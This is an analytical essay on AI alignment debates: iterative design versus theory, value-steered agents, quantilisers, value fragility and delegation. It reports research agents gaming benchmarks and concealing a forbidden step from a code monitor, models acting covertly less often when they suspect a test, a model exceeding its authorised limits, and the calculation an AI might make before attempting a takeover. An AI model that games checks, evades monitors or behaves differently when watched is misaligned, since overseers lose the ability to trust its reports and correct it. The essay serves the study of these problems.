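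This argument contains two claims that people often confuse. The first is that the last step allows no second try, and the second is that we learn too little about that step from earlier tries. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) accepts the first, rejects the second, and accuses Yudkowsky of equivocating between them.

The first claim is nearly true by definition, because a critical try is one whose failure nobody could undo. It also applies to many ordinary projects. Engineers can't recall a space probe for repairs, for example, but they can test its engines on the ground. To conclude that trial and error can't replace theory, we also need the second claim.

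How much we can learn from earlier tries depends on how closely they resemble the last one. If a system passes all 3,000 tests it is given, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%, because a system that failed that often would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. But this assumes that the system will meet the same kinds of cases in use. The tests don't justify the same confidence about new kinds of cases, such as an opportunity to take over the world.

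Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect a large difference. Developers can't train a system by letting it do lethal things and then correcting it, so they have to train it at a safe level of capability, and the training has to carry over to a dangerous one. Some problems may not appear until the system is very capable. One of these is that the system changes its behaviour to deceive its programmers. If we know nothing about when this will happen relative to the other problems, he says, we should guess that about half of them will first appear after systems have begun to deceive people.

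That estimate is weak because it assumes complete ignorance about the order of the problems, and even then the true share could be anything from almost none to almost all. Christiano also questions whether the share matters much. If people can't solve deception, they are in serious trouble whatever else is on the list, and if they can, they can go on to study the later problems.

Researchers could create dangerous problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky agrees that this would help if they foresee all the problems, manage to create them, and find solutions that still work on the real ones. The supplement adds that a system that believes in a fake opportunity to take over is weak enough to be fooled. To apply the results to a system that wasn't fooled, researchers would need a theory of how minds change as they become more capable, and they would have had no chance to test that theory on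 such a system.

### Gradual progress and near misses

Christiano doubts that AI will advance in one large leap. Developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases, instead of aligning a weak system and hoping its alignment survives a sudden change. He also expects that before any AI can build the technology to overpower us, others will have done things almost as impressive. It would be difficult for a system to hide its abilities, because training constantly selects for impressive work. So people should see many smaller failures first, and they can study toy versions of the dangerous ones.

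*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* similarly argues that AI's abilities have grown quickly but continuously, and that different skills pass the human level at different times. People who use AI also get better at defending themselves and at studying how to control it as AI improves. On this view, developers have more than one chance to get things right.

A commenter on the review replies that continuous progress doesn't remove the need to generalise. However slowly capabilities grow, there is still a difference between failures that people can learn from and a failure that kills them. This is correct, but small steps could make the generalisation much easier. A method that has worked on ten generations of models, each slightly more capable than the last, is more likely to work on the eleventh than one that people have tested only on the first.

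Another comment describes how this could still fail. Suppose a scheming AI above capability level X can reliably avoid detection, and AI systems can take over at a higher level Y. Researchers can study schemers only below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y. Every generation in between would pass the tests, so increasing capability in smaller steps wouldn't give researchers any more information about scheming.

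According to the review, it is implausible that a model would hide its intentions completely while still making mistakes at everything else. If each of ten generations of models had an independent 20% chance of revealing its intentions, there would be an 89% chance that at least one did. The chances probably wouldn't be independent, since models from the same company share much of their training and might have the same blind spots or skill at hiding. Even so, completely hidden failure requires a fairly specific pattern, in which models become good at deception early and stay good at it.

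Trial and error also requires people to respond to the failures they see. The review acknowledges that developers might explain failures away, so that humanity would get many tries and fail at all of them. Christiano shares this worry because he thinks companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial pressure won't force them to solve it in time. He therefore thinks the lack of a second critical try makes the problem much harder for institutions, but not so much harder for science. If he is right, rules that make developers act on warnings are at least as necessary as a mathematical theory.

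### Is it a false dichotomy?

Wentworth's division of the future into worlds where iterative design works and worlds where it fails has also drawn criticism, because the usefulness of iterative design could be a matter of degree. At one extreme, companies fix every serious problem because customers complain, and at the other, no amount of testing helps. In between, researchers succeed only because they deliberately search for failures that customers would never have reported and use them to develop better techniques.

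Wentworth thinks these middle cases are too rare to matter much, since we are generally unlikely to succeed or fail by a small margin. Ordinary business already includes a huge amount of iteration, and he doubts that a little more of it would make the difference between failure and success.

But research can look for problems that no ordinary user would report, as when a researcher deliberately trains a model to deceive and then tries to catch it. Wentworth also offers little evidence that the middle cases are rare, so his argument supports some investment in theory but doesn't show that experiments are a waste of effort.

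### Harms's 11%

Harms responded to Wentworth's challenge in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (October 2025), which asks whether developers could start with a system that is only roughly corrigible and improve it step by step until it is fully corrigible. He agrees with Wentworth that this probably wouldn't work, and thinks it would be reckless to try with a superintelligence, but they disagree about whether we already know it can't work.

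Harms imagines an AI called Yunna, about as capable as a thousand very clever people working together at high speed. Its developers have trained it on a vast number of carefully checked but imperfect examples of accepting correction. They can read its reasoning in ordinary language and control how many copies run. Specialists examine its internal workings and set traps for it. All of them are extremely cautious, and the person in charge is wise and good.

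In this setting, he thinks the overseers might notice a jump in capability and stop. A roughly corrigible system would search its own reasoning for schemes and report them. It could also help people understand corrigibility better. To guard against persuasion, the developers could have programs reword its arguments before giving them to a council of sceptical philosophers.

Harms reduces Wentworth's reasons for failure to three risks. He gives sudden capability gains a 25% chance of causing doom, deception and hidden problems 50%, and confusion about what corrigibility is or how to measure it 70%. Treating the risks as independent, he gets a chance of success of

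0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.11.

He describes these figures as thinking out loud, and the result is quite sensitive to them. If each risk were ten percentage points lower, the chance of success would be about 20%. If the risks tended to occur together, for instance because a careful team avoids all of them, the chance could reach 30%. But the people in the story are unusually wise and face no pressure from competitors, so the estimate is too high for a typical company.

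Wentworth objects to the idea that Yunna would search its own mind for problems. Training acts on a system's outputs, so it can reward reports that sound like the result of self-examination but can't directly reward the examination itself. Faking such a report might well be easier than carrying out the examination, and would sometimes earn a better score. Both people and current models already make up explanations of how they reached an answer.

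Harms answers with the example of a student who solves algebra problems. One correct answer doesn't prove that the student understands algebra, because the student might be cheating or reading the teacher's face. But the teacher can set harder problems, leave the room and ask for an essay on the principles, and each success is some evidence of understanding. Behaviour can also be evidence of what an agent wants. If a beaver builds a dam over a loudspeaker that plays the sound of running water, the beaver probably wants to stop the noise.

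But unlike a beaver, a capable AI might know that it is in an experiment. Wentworth objects more broadly that people who rely on indirect measurements usually misunderstand how those measurements relate to what they care about. He thinks they may be no better than chance at judging which way the evidence points, so they would often do better to ignore it.

Earlier experiments partly support him. The CoinRun agent's critic was misleading about what the agent would do, and the model trained on synthetic documents about cheating passed every check before it went wrong. But ordinary questions exposed broad misalignment in models trained on bad advice, and researchers then found internal features that helped explain it. Behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what happens inside a system, but it can still be informative, especially alongside other methods.

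### Theory has to make the same leap

*A Closer Look at Before and After* gives an example in which theory could fail too. Aliens offer Earth great wealth for making a delivery to another star, but will destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Scientists have just discovered Newtonian mechanics, which predicts almost everything they can measure but would fail at speeds close to that of light. The only warnings would be a few small anomalies, such as a drift in Mercury's orbit that differs from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century.

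Researchers in agent foundations want a theory like Newtonian mechanics, which was simple, mathematical and accurate in a vast range of cases. Yet people learned where Newtonian mechanics stops working from observation, not from its equations. A theory of agency could have similarly unknown limits, and people would have to apply it to a superintelligence after checking it only on weaker systems.

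Proofs don't avoid this problem, because somebody has to check that their assumptions are true of the actual system. For example, before relying on the natural latents theorem, developers would have to find out whether a superintelligence's predictions matched their own and whether its concepts met the theorem's other conditions.

Theory can offer a list of things to check, like the conditions that a one-time pad's key must meet. Developers who train a model until it behaves well have no such list, so they can't easily tell which change in the model or its surroundings will undo the training. Theory could make experiments more informative, but it couldn't replace them. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody should be trying to build a superintelligence at all, and they don't conclude that a few more years of theory would make it safe to continue.

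### Automating the repairs

AI systems can now do much of the trial and error themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked research agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known problems in smaller models, including deception, excessive agreement with users, power seeking and reward hacking.

For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. A separate monitor checked the code. The agent then trained a model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes, received its scores and tried again. The agents shared their results, but they couldn't use test questions as training data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

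The scores came from three to five benchmarks for each problem. On each one, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the new method had closed:

closed = (score − original score) / (1 − original score).

They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which gives uneven improvement a lower score. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks but only 10% on a third, the ordinary average would be 57%, while the geometric mean would be 40%. If it made no progress on one of the benchmarks, its score would be zero. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

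The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their leading methods beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and reduced misbehaviour in nearly all of the longer simulated conversations designed to provoke it. But when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. This is what we would expect from Goodhart's law, and it suggests that using varied proxies can prevent some of the damage caused by optimising for a proxy.

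For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method for the same benchmarks. The best agent-designed method did better on all seven problems for which they submitted ideas. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 methods, so some of its advantage will have been luck.

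This makes the study an interesting comparison of trial and error with getting it right first time, but a poor comparison of people with machines. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both improved the safety score and preserved the model's abilities. The people were experienced and worked on familiar problems with known tests, yet their first tries often failed. That shows how much iteration can achieve, but also how worrying it would be to have only one try.

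Other studies support the same conclusion. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reports that an automated agent reduced failures such as political bias with minimal human help. In another 2026 project, Anthropic had agents investigate how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. That problem is closer to the one people would face with a superintelligence, because the supervisor knows less than the system being supervised.

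Chen and colleagues chose problems that people had already noticed and learned to measure. Their agents speed up the search for changes that work, but they depend on somebody having built good tests. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and others, who argue that automated research could be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, where flawed human judgement would let errors through. The first version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked, but people choose the benchmarks and can choose badly. The revised version drops that phrase, along with "reliably" in the title.

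The agents sometimes tried to exploit the process too. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) and excluded those runs, but the figure leaves out any cheating they missed. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might give it a higher score. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark, or concealed a forbidden step so that the monitor would approve their code. The concealment resembles what the software executive's developers did, except that here the researchers caught it.

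### When models recognise a test

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, shows why detection may become harder. The two organisations trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against covert action, such as secretly withholding information or breaking a restriction. In tests across many situations unlike its training, the model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

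But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers found that covert actions became less common when they made models more aware of being tested, and more common when they made them less aware. So the improvement came partly from training and perhaps partly from models behaving better when they thought they were being tested.

Suppose a model acts covertly 10% of the time when it classifies a situation as real and 1% of the time when it classifies it as a test. If it recognises 30% of tests, its measured rate of covert action will be 7.3%. If it learns to recognise 90% of them, the measured rate will fall by almost three quarters, to 1.9%, even though its behaviour in situations it classifies as real hasn't changed.

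This is some of the best evidence for premise 4, because it affects the step that all the repairs depend on. It doesn't show that the models had a long-term plan to deceive anyone, since a model could behave better when it suspects a test without having such a plan. The experiment also shows iterative design working at a higher level, since the researchers noticed a flaw in their own tests and measured its effect. They could do this partly because the models wrote down their suspicions that they were being tested. A model that recognised tests without saying so would be much harder to study.

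### Stopping a release

Developers have sometimes acted on test results. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

It would also be a favourable case for testing, since the model showed the fault where testers were looking. Cancelling the release wouldn't repair the model. The developer might find the cause, or might just train the model until it passed the tests, which is the mistake Wentworth expects.

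A system could also become dangerous during training or internal use, before the developer decides whether to release it. To guard against this, the developer could stop training whenever a model exceeded its permitted limits, and resume only with good reason to think that better safeguards would work.

Such a condition in effect requires a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long prepared safety cases, and they can usually draw on well-understood physics and records of past accidents. In a safety case for a more capable AI model, developers would have to explain why results from earlier models still apply to it. If the model might recognise its tests, they couldn't do this with more results from the same tests. They would then need evidence about how the model works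 inside, or a tested theory of how its behaviour changes as it becomes more capable.

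## Whether alignment needs concepts this robust

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in a series of 2022 essays that a system's values don't have to withstand every plan the system could think of. If he is right, a safety case would be much easier to write. Others have suggested limiting how hard a system optimises, or have questioned whether slightly wrong values would do much harm.

### Values that steer the search

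The argument for robust concepts often assumes a system that generates plans, scores them with an evaluator, and carries out the plan with the highest score. The evaluator has to be right about every plan the system can find, because a single badly overrated plan would win. Turner is about 95% confident that developers won't train an evaluator that is secure against a planner as intelligent as itself, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter. He concludes that developers should stop aiming for such systems rather than try to build a better evaluator.

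His alternative starts from the idea that a value is an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. Someone who values sweets has thousands of small dispositions, such as reaching for a sweet when they see one, planning a trip to the shop when they are hungry, and salivating when they hear the word. If they stopped salivating at the word, they would still value sweets.

This person likes sweets, but nothing in their head scores every possible future by the number of sweets in it, so there is nothing to maximise. Someone who searched for the input that most strongly activated the dispositions behind that liking would probably find something bizarre. For the same reason, Turner doubts that his brain contains a true name for his own values.

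He compares two imaginary children whose mother wants them to take school seriously. Evaluation-child cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well, while value-child cares about actually working hard and behaving well. At first they act alike. Then evaluation-child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously gives higher ratings to plans that involve the teacher, so the child spends less time working and more time near the gym. Once he is far cleverer than his mother, he discovers that a string of scribbles on a blackboard would make his model of her return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child has no reason to look for the scribbles, because he can predict that writing them wouldn't get any work done.

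Turner doesn't object to using scores in training, since rewards shape a system without necessarily becoming its goal. He also doesn't object to comparing plans. For example, someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluator, but his aim is to have fun with his brother, not to find the highest-rated plan.

Turner rejects the ideal of choosing the highest-scoring of all possible plans, which is how AIXI works. A large enough set of plans will include some that corrupt the scoring, so the agent can't be relied on to ignore the bad ones. Even if enhanced humans spent 5,000 years thinking about each plan before scoring it, Turner expects that some plan would impair their judgement and make them return a huge number. He sees the same problem whether the goal is human flourishing, planting flowers or playing noughts and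 crosses, and takes this as a sign that the problem comes from the design rather than the goals.

An agent that considers fewer plans is less likely to find one that its proxy wildly overrates. If one plan in 1,000 is overrated this way, a search through 1,000 plans will probably find one, while a search through five has a 0.5% chance. But after 1,000 decisions with five plans each, the chance that the agent has found at least one is over 99%, so considering fewer plans isn't enough by itself.

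Turner answers that a reflective agent, one that can predict the effects of its own thinking, avoids plans that would trick it into acting against its values. He gives the example of a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he enters a certain holiday home. If the man knows this, he will stay away and try to change. Similarly, an AI that wants diamonds could predict that imagining a manipulative superintelligence in detail would leave it deceived and with fewer diamonds, so it would work on its manufacturing methods instead.

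### Why were those plans selected?

One commenter replied that a capable agent's plans are strongly selected whatever goes on inside it, because very few plans achieve extraordinary results and something must pick them out. Anyone who proposes an alignment method therefore has to explain why it selects plans for good outcomes and not for something slightly different. Evaluation-child might trick his evaluator, and value-child might have learned the wrong value. The commenter imagines an "almost-value-child" who values doing difficult things that require hard work, so he signs up for harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse marks.

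The same could happen to the diamond-making AI. If developers once rewarded it for a picture of a diamond that they mistook for a real one, it might come to value pictures of diamonds. It would then use its ability to protect its values to protect the wrong one. The CoinRun agent had this problem on a small scale. It failed without searching for flaws in an evaluator, because its tendency to move right was itself a mistaken influence on its decisions.

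Turner replies that values needn't be perfect. He expects that superintelligent versions of two fanatics, one who loves pink diamonds and one who loves white ones, would both make diamonds, but that an AI that wanted high evaluations of its diamond-making would not. The commenter agrees that removing one small disposition won't destroy a value, but worries that an AI might value the wrong thing from the start.

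A defender of Turner's view argued that the evaluator design requires developers both to make the system want a high score and to make the evaluator impossible to exploit. The other design only requires them to instil the right value. The commenter thinks both designs depend on judging the system's plans accurately. Developers who can do this already have a good evaluator, while those who can't will reward the wrong plans in training and instil the wrong values.

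The commenter concedes that this argument is loose, because instilling a value might require judging plans only 80% as well as possible, while an evaluator that the system is trying to exploit might need more than 99%. This helps Turner's case considerably, because developers can do much of their judging while the system is weak and isn't trying to fool them, whereas such an evaluator has to keep working as the system becomes more capable. Still, nobody knows how accurate the judging in training has to be, and an unnoticed mistake could become a lasting value.

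### Better evaluators and changing values

Another commenter thinks Turner's objection applies only to evaluators that are simple and never updated. An evaluator could also examine the reasoning behind a plan and mark down anything that looked suspicious. It could reject plans that made the planner more capable without also improving the evaluator. It could even judge the search itself. An evaluator that took account of its own blind spots might give a very low score to the plan "consider every possible plan and do the one I rate highest".

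This is much the same caution that Turner expects from a reflective agent, so the two designs look more alike. But he still finds something perverse about a design in which one part tries to fool another. He compares it to a toaster with a small refrigerator inside to cool the toast.

The commenter who defended better evaluators replies that Turner's design only moves the conflict. If an AI's concept of a diamond differs from its programmer's, the AI may discover a new way to make diamonds that it considers brilliant and the programmer considers an exploit. For example, it might find that allowing a few impurities would save 0.001% of its energy. Across a huge number of factories, that saving would be worth a lot of thought, and the AI would have to decide how impure a diamond can be. As with carbon-14, its original value might not determine the answer.

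Another objection is that Turner's picture may describe only immature agents. Suppose value-child moves to a tropical island, where he studies by video and his grandmother keeps baking him cakes. The situations that used to prompt him to work no longer occur. He could adapt much faster if he worked out what his habits were for and made "work hard" an explicit goal. But an agent that does this might combine its values into something unexpected. A person with separate inclinations to be a good friend, cheer people up and not kill anyone might turn them into a general theory of welfare, then do something terrible to promote welfare. The agent would again have a goal to maximise, so Goodhart's law would apply.

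Turner therefore denies premise 3 for an agent's own values but accepts it for evaluators. He thinks a value can be unreliable in unchecked cases and still lead to good results, because the agent will avoid the cases that would break it. The selection argument supports the premise for both designs. The commenter who wants better evaluators thinks an evaluator doesn't have to fail in new cases if it can improve as they arise.

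None of these objections removes the need to know what a system has learned. If Turner's is right, though, developers would need to know less. They would need to recognise a value good enough to steer a reflective agent, which might be much easier than writing a definition that no plan could exploit.

### Limiting the pressure

Another approach is to accept an imperfect goal and limit how hard the system optimises for it. This challenges premise 2, because the system mostly keeps to actions that people might have taken anyway. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, developed a system of this kind called a quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, describes a quantiliser based on human behaviour as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

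A quantiliser needs a trusted distribution γ, which might give each action the probability that a person would take it. The quantiliser ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. If q is 1, it imitates people. As q approaches zero, it gets closer to always choosing the highest-ranked action that a person might take.

Suppose each action a causes some amount of harm c(a), which is never negative and which the utility function may ignore completely. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantiliser takes action a. Actions in the top fraction become 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest are ruled out, so Q(a) is never more than γ(a)/q. Therefore

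Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a).

The quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. If a person would cause a disaster once in a million actions, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would cause one at most once in ten thousand. It reaches that limit only if all the disastrous actions rank in the top 1%.

The proof holds for any utility function, so the function's errors can be arbitrarily large, even heavy-tailed. A penalty on KL divergence doesn't protect against these errors in the same way. In the earlier chatbot example, a disastrously overrated answer became a billion times as likely with almost no increase in KL divergence. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 could make it at most 100 times as likely.

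No other strategy with the same guarantee as a quantiliser achieves higher expected utility. If we don't know which actions are harmful, all the harm might come from a single one. To guarantee that expected harm is at most 1/q times the trusted level, a system must therefore give each action a a probability of at most γ(a)/q. A quantiliser gets the most utility within those limits by starting with the highest-ranked action and giving each action in turn as much probability as the limit allows, until the probabilities add up to 1.

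Quantilisers also improve on the simpler idea of telling a system to find a plan that is good enough, because such a system might build a maximiser to find one. People would hardly ever do that, so neither would a quantiliser based on their behaviour.

### What a quantiliser can't do

The guarantee depends on how good the trusted distribution is. Turner asks which distribution and threshold would yield mostly real diamonds, and doubts that any threshold would work if every possible plan were equally likely. Human behaviour is a better basis for the distribution, but the system has to predict it accurately, including rare and terrible actions. If people cause a disaster one time in a million but the system's model of them puts the rate at one in a thousand, the limit on the probability of disaster for q = 0.01 rises from one in ten thousand to one in ten.

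Given a good enough model of people, a developer could get the same guarantee by drawing 100 actions from it and taking the best, since this can't make any action more than 100 times as likely as it is under the model. But in a discussion in the research organisation Forethought's newsletter, someone who worked on a related proposal for risk-averse AI says that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem.

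Repeated use weakens the guarantee. If a quantiliser makes 10,000 independent decisions, each with a one in ten thousand chance of disaster, there is a 63% chance of at least one disaster. A person whose risk is one in a million per decision would have a 1% chance over the same number of decisions. The gap is much larger when harm takes several steps. Suppose a disaster requires five unusual choices in a row, and a person would make each one 1% of the time. The person would make all five about once in ten billion attempts. A quantiliser that chose each step separately, with q = 0.01, could make all five every time. MIRI notes that Taylor found ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

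Quantilising over whole plans restores the factor of 100, but it also limits what the system can achieve, because the proof applies to benefits as well as harms. If a person would find the cure for a disease once in a trillion attempts, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would find it at most once in ten billion. To make the cure likely, q would have to be close to one in a trillion, and then the guarantee would allow harm to increase a trillionfold.

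Quantilisers therefore suit tasks that people could already do at their best. A developer who wanted a superintelligence to do things no person could do would have to give up either most of that ability or most of the guarantee. Quantilisers therefore do little to weaken premise 2 for the systems the argument is about, although a less capable system might still help people with alignment research.

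### Is value fragile?

Even a system that optimises without limit might not need perfect values. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, examines the claim that slightly different values will lead to very different outcomes under extreme optimisation. The idea goes back to Yudkowsky, who argued that if the values guiding the future are even slightly wrong, nearly everything people care about could be lost.

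A lot depends on what kind of difference counts as slight. In the earlier example of a content recommendation system, people valued four things equally, and leaving out diversity and well-being reduced the total by 29%, from a possible 20 to 14.1. If the designers had instead included those two at half their proper weight, a perfect optimiser would have produced about 6.3 units each of revenue and engagement and 3.2 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 19. Getting two of the weights badly wrong therefore lowers the total by only 5%.

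Carlsmith also gives cases where the claim fails. A universe full of paperclips would satisfy someone who wants at least one paperclip, and someone who cares only about preventing suffering might find it fairly acceptable too. He worries that paperclips are a misleading example, because the values of an AI that wants only paperclips differ more than slightly from ours. He suggests thinking instead about an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. It is still unknown how much optimisation it would take for this AI to behave very differently from the intended one.

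An AI that cared a little about how things went by human standards might also leave people with a good future. Suppose it divides the universe's resources between its own projects and ours, and gives our welfare 1% of the weight. If each side's welfare rises in proportion to its resources, the AI will keep everything, because a unit is always worth more to it in its own projects. But if each side's welfare rises with the logarithm of its resources, the AI will give us 1%, which is far more than humanity has now. So a little goodwill can be enough if the AI gets diminishing returns from resources.

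Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, made a related criticism in 2022. She pointed out that an AI's values might differ from ours no more than people's values already differ from one another. She also questioned whether learned concepts are as fragile as a written list of rules. Someone describing a human face in rules might forget the nose, but image generators have learned to produce convincing faces with noses.

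An image generator produces typical faces, but searching for the image that a face-recognition network scores most highly might produce something that doesn't look like a face at all. Grace's example is therefore good evidence that machines can learn complicated human concepts, but weaker evidence that those concepts would survive being maximised. The example fits Turner's view that a system can use a concept without searching for whatever scores highest on it.

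Value fragility also affects whether an AI would try to seize power. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. If its values are close enough to ours that it rates a human-run world at 99, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 99%. If it rates that world at 10, any chance above 10% is enough. Carlsmith points out that an AI that could take over with almost no risk might do so even to gain the last 1% of value, so fragility isn't needed to explain the danger in that case. In less extreme cases, roughly right values would make a takeover less tempting, as would credible promises to share power with AI systems.

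### Delegating to an imperfect agent

People often delegate decisions to others who don't share all their values. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) give the example of a financial adviser who charges fees that the client would rather not pay. They study when such delegation is rational, given how closely the agent's values match the client's, how accurate its beliefs are, and what options it has (its "reach").

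They prove that a person should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if she and the agent are almost perfectly aligned. More exactly, if she learned the agent's beliefs and values and then preferred one option to another, the agent would have to prefer it too. Otherwise she and the agent would rank some pair of options in opposite orders, and she wouldn't want the agent to choose between them. The theorem assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the decisions cover a rich enough set of options.

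The theorem sets a very strict standard, so it doesn't necessarily confirm that value is fragile. Delegating violates the standard if it loses the person a penny on a single decision. If the agent shares her beliefs and its utility function never differs from hers by more than e, delegating lowers her expected utility by at most 2e on any decision. She might happily accept that loss to save time.

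Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less agreement. In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, which gains her 2 on average. Bob can look into another box before deciding for her, which rules out one of the three amounts. If he shared Alice's values, she would gain 2.33 on average. But his own payoff for opening the box is either 4 more than hers or 3 less, with equal probability, and he acts on that. Alice then gains only 1.92 on average, so she should decide for herself. Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion, although their total for Bob leaves out two of his correct choices. If his payoff differed from hers by only 0.9 in either direction, he would make the same choices as if he shared her values, and she would lose nothing from the misalignment.

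The options an agent can access can matter more than its accuracy or alignment. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes, with average payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67. She leaves the last one shut. If each box is equally likely to come up, she gets 0.67 on average. Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice, but he also has access to two more boxes, with average payoffs of 2.5 and 5. He gets 1.9 on average, so he could charge Alice up to 1.23 and she would still benefit from delegating.

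But suppose Bob can also choose a sixth box, which he likes but is worth −100 to Alice. Her average result falls to about −15. A superintelligence would have far more options than any human adviser, including some that nobody has considered and some that nobody could undo. Letting it run a company or a government would come close to delegating every possible decision, while asking it to check proofs might require very little alignment, as long as it couldn't do anything else.

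Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people could learn when to delegate by trying it repeatedly and comparing the results. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning algorithm settles on the right policy. They add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

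## Whether such a theory exists and could arrive in time

Robust concepts of agency can help to align a superintelligence only if someone finds them before anyone builds one. Premise 5 claims both that such formal concepts exist and that people can find them in time. The first claim could be true without the second, because even a simple theory of agency could take another century to find.

### Momentum and fitness

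An object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, whether the object is a planet or a tennis ball. Evolutionary fitness is as important to biology as momentum is to physics, but nobody can calculate an animal's fitness from a short list of its traits, because it depends on nearly everything about the animal and its surroundings. For example, thick fur helps a fox in the Arctic but could kill it in a desert.

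*Something like realism about rationality* on Issa Rice's wiki records that the AI researcher Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like fitness. He was sceptical of agent foundations partly because he doubted this view. Human brains are messy, and so are the neural networks that come closest to matching them.

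Some readers replied that fitness is more mathematical than Ngo allowed. Biologists can define it as an organism's expected number of descendants, and they have exact equations for how genes spread. In a simple model, a gene carried by 1% of the population will reach half the population in about 460 generations if its carriers leave 1% more offspring than everyone else. But nobody can use that equation to work out which genes give the advantage. Theories of agency may end up in a similar position. Expected utility theory already describes what an ideal agent does with a given goal, but it doesn't help developers find out which goal a trained network has.

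Another reply was that a theory of a whole class of things can be simpler than a description of any one of them. Physicists can explain planetary orbits without describing the Earth's coastlines, so a theory of intelligence might be simple even though brains aren't. But good solutions to a simple problem can be complicated. The ordinary way to multiply two 1,000-by-1,000 grids of numbers is easy to explain and takes a billion multiplications. Strassen's method takes about 260 million but is harder to follow, and the methods fastest in theory are so complicated that nobody uses them. If intelligence is similar, the best systems a real computer can run will be much more complicated than AIXI.

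Several agent foundations researchers said that Ngo had misidentified the disagreement. One doesn't believe in a single true theory of rationality either, but works on agent foundations because he is still confused about agents and thinks safety work looks hopeless while people are that confused. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, said that giving up realism wouldn't much change how important he thinks the work is. That is a reasonable position on the weak version of the claim, since a partial theory of a messy subject can be useful. Defending the strong version, that a theory is both necessary and achievable, also requires some reason to think such a theory exists.

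In 2025, after a critic of agent foundations quoted Ngo's old argument, Ngo replied that he now basically endorses something very close to the view he had criticised. He wants to treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he describes the principles of agency as "scale-free", so evidence about economies and politics could improve technical work on alignment. This resembles Wentworth's hope for a theory that covers bacteria and markets, though neither of them has such a theory yet.

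### Is agency like life?

In *We are confused about agency*, Wyeth (2026), who works on agent foundations, is about 65% confident that the title, a common slogan in the field, is wrong. People often use the slogan as a reason to delay AI until the mathematics is done. By "confused", Wyeth means lacking even the concepts needed to discuss something, but economics, statistics, game theory and learning theory already share many powerful concepts. He thinks someone who mastered them all could explain agency almost as well as evolution and genetics explain life.

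Wyeth expects agency to be like biology. Biology has general principles, such as natural selection, and thermodynamics limits what any organism can do, but it also has a huge variety of mechanisms that no single formula covers.

Wyeth doesn't think this solves alignment. He wants researchers to work directly on narrower confusions, such as what it would mean for people to be able to read what a powerful learning system knows, or for one system to reliably let another correct it. Demski might group these under "understanding trust", since the first concerns our trust in the AI and the second its trust in us.

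Ngo objects that this isn't how science advances. He takes the slogan to mean that expected utility theory has anomalies that point to a much better theory, just as puzzles about space and time pointed to relativity. He thinks researchers should follow the clearest anomalies, whether or not they seem relevant to safety. Wyeth answers that Einstein did start from a specific problem, the constant speed of light, and that progress outside physics rarely looks like relativity. He compares AI safety to landing on the Moon, where people start with a particular goal and try to overcome whatever is in the way.

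Another commenter argued that a theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the limits disappear, much as relativity gives Newton's results at low speeds. Wyeth accepts this as a test for any such theory but correctly points out that a test doesn't show that such a theory exists. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes even the existing theory, the expected utility model, as a family of models that differ on questions such as whether an agent's choices must be consistent over time.

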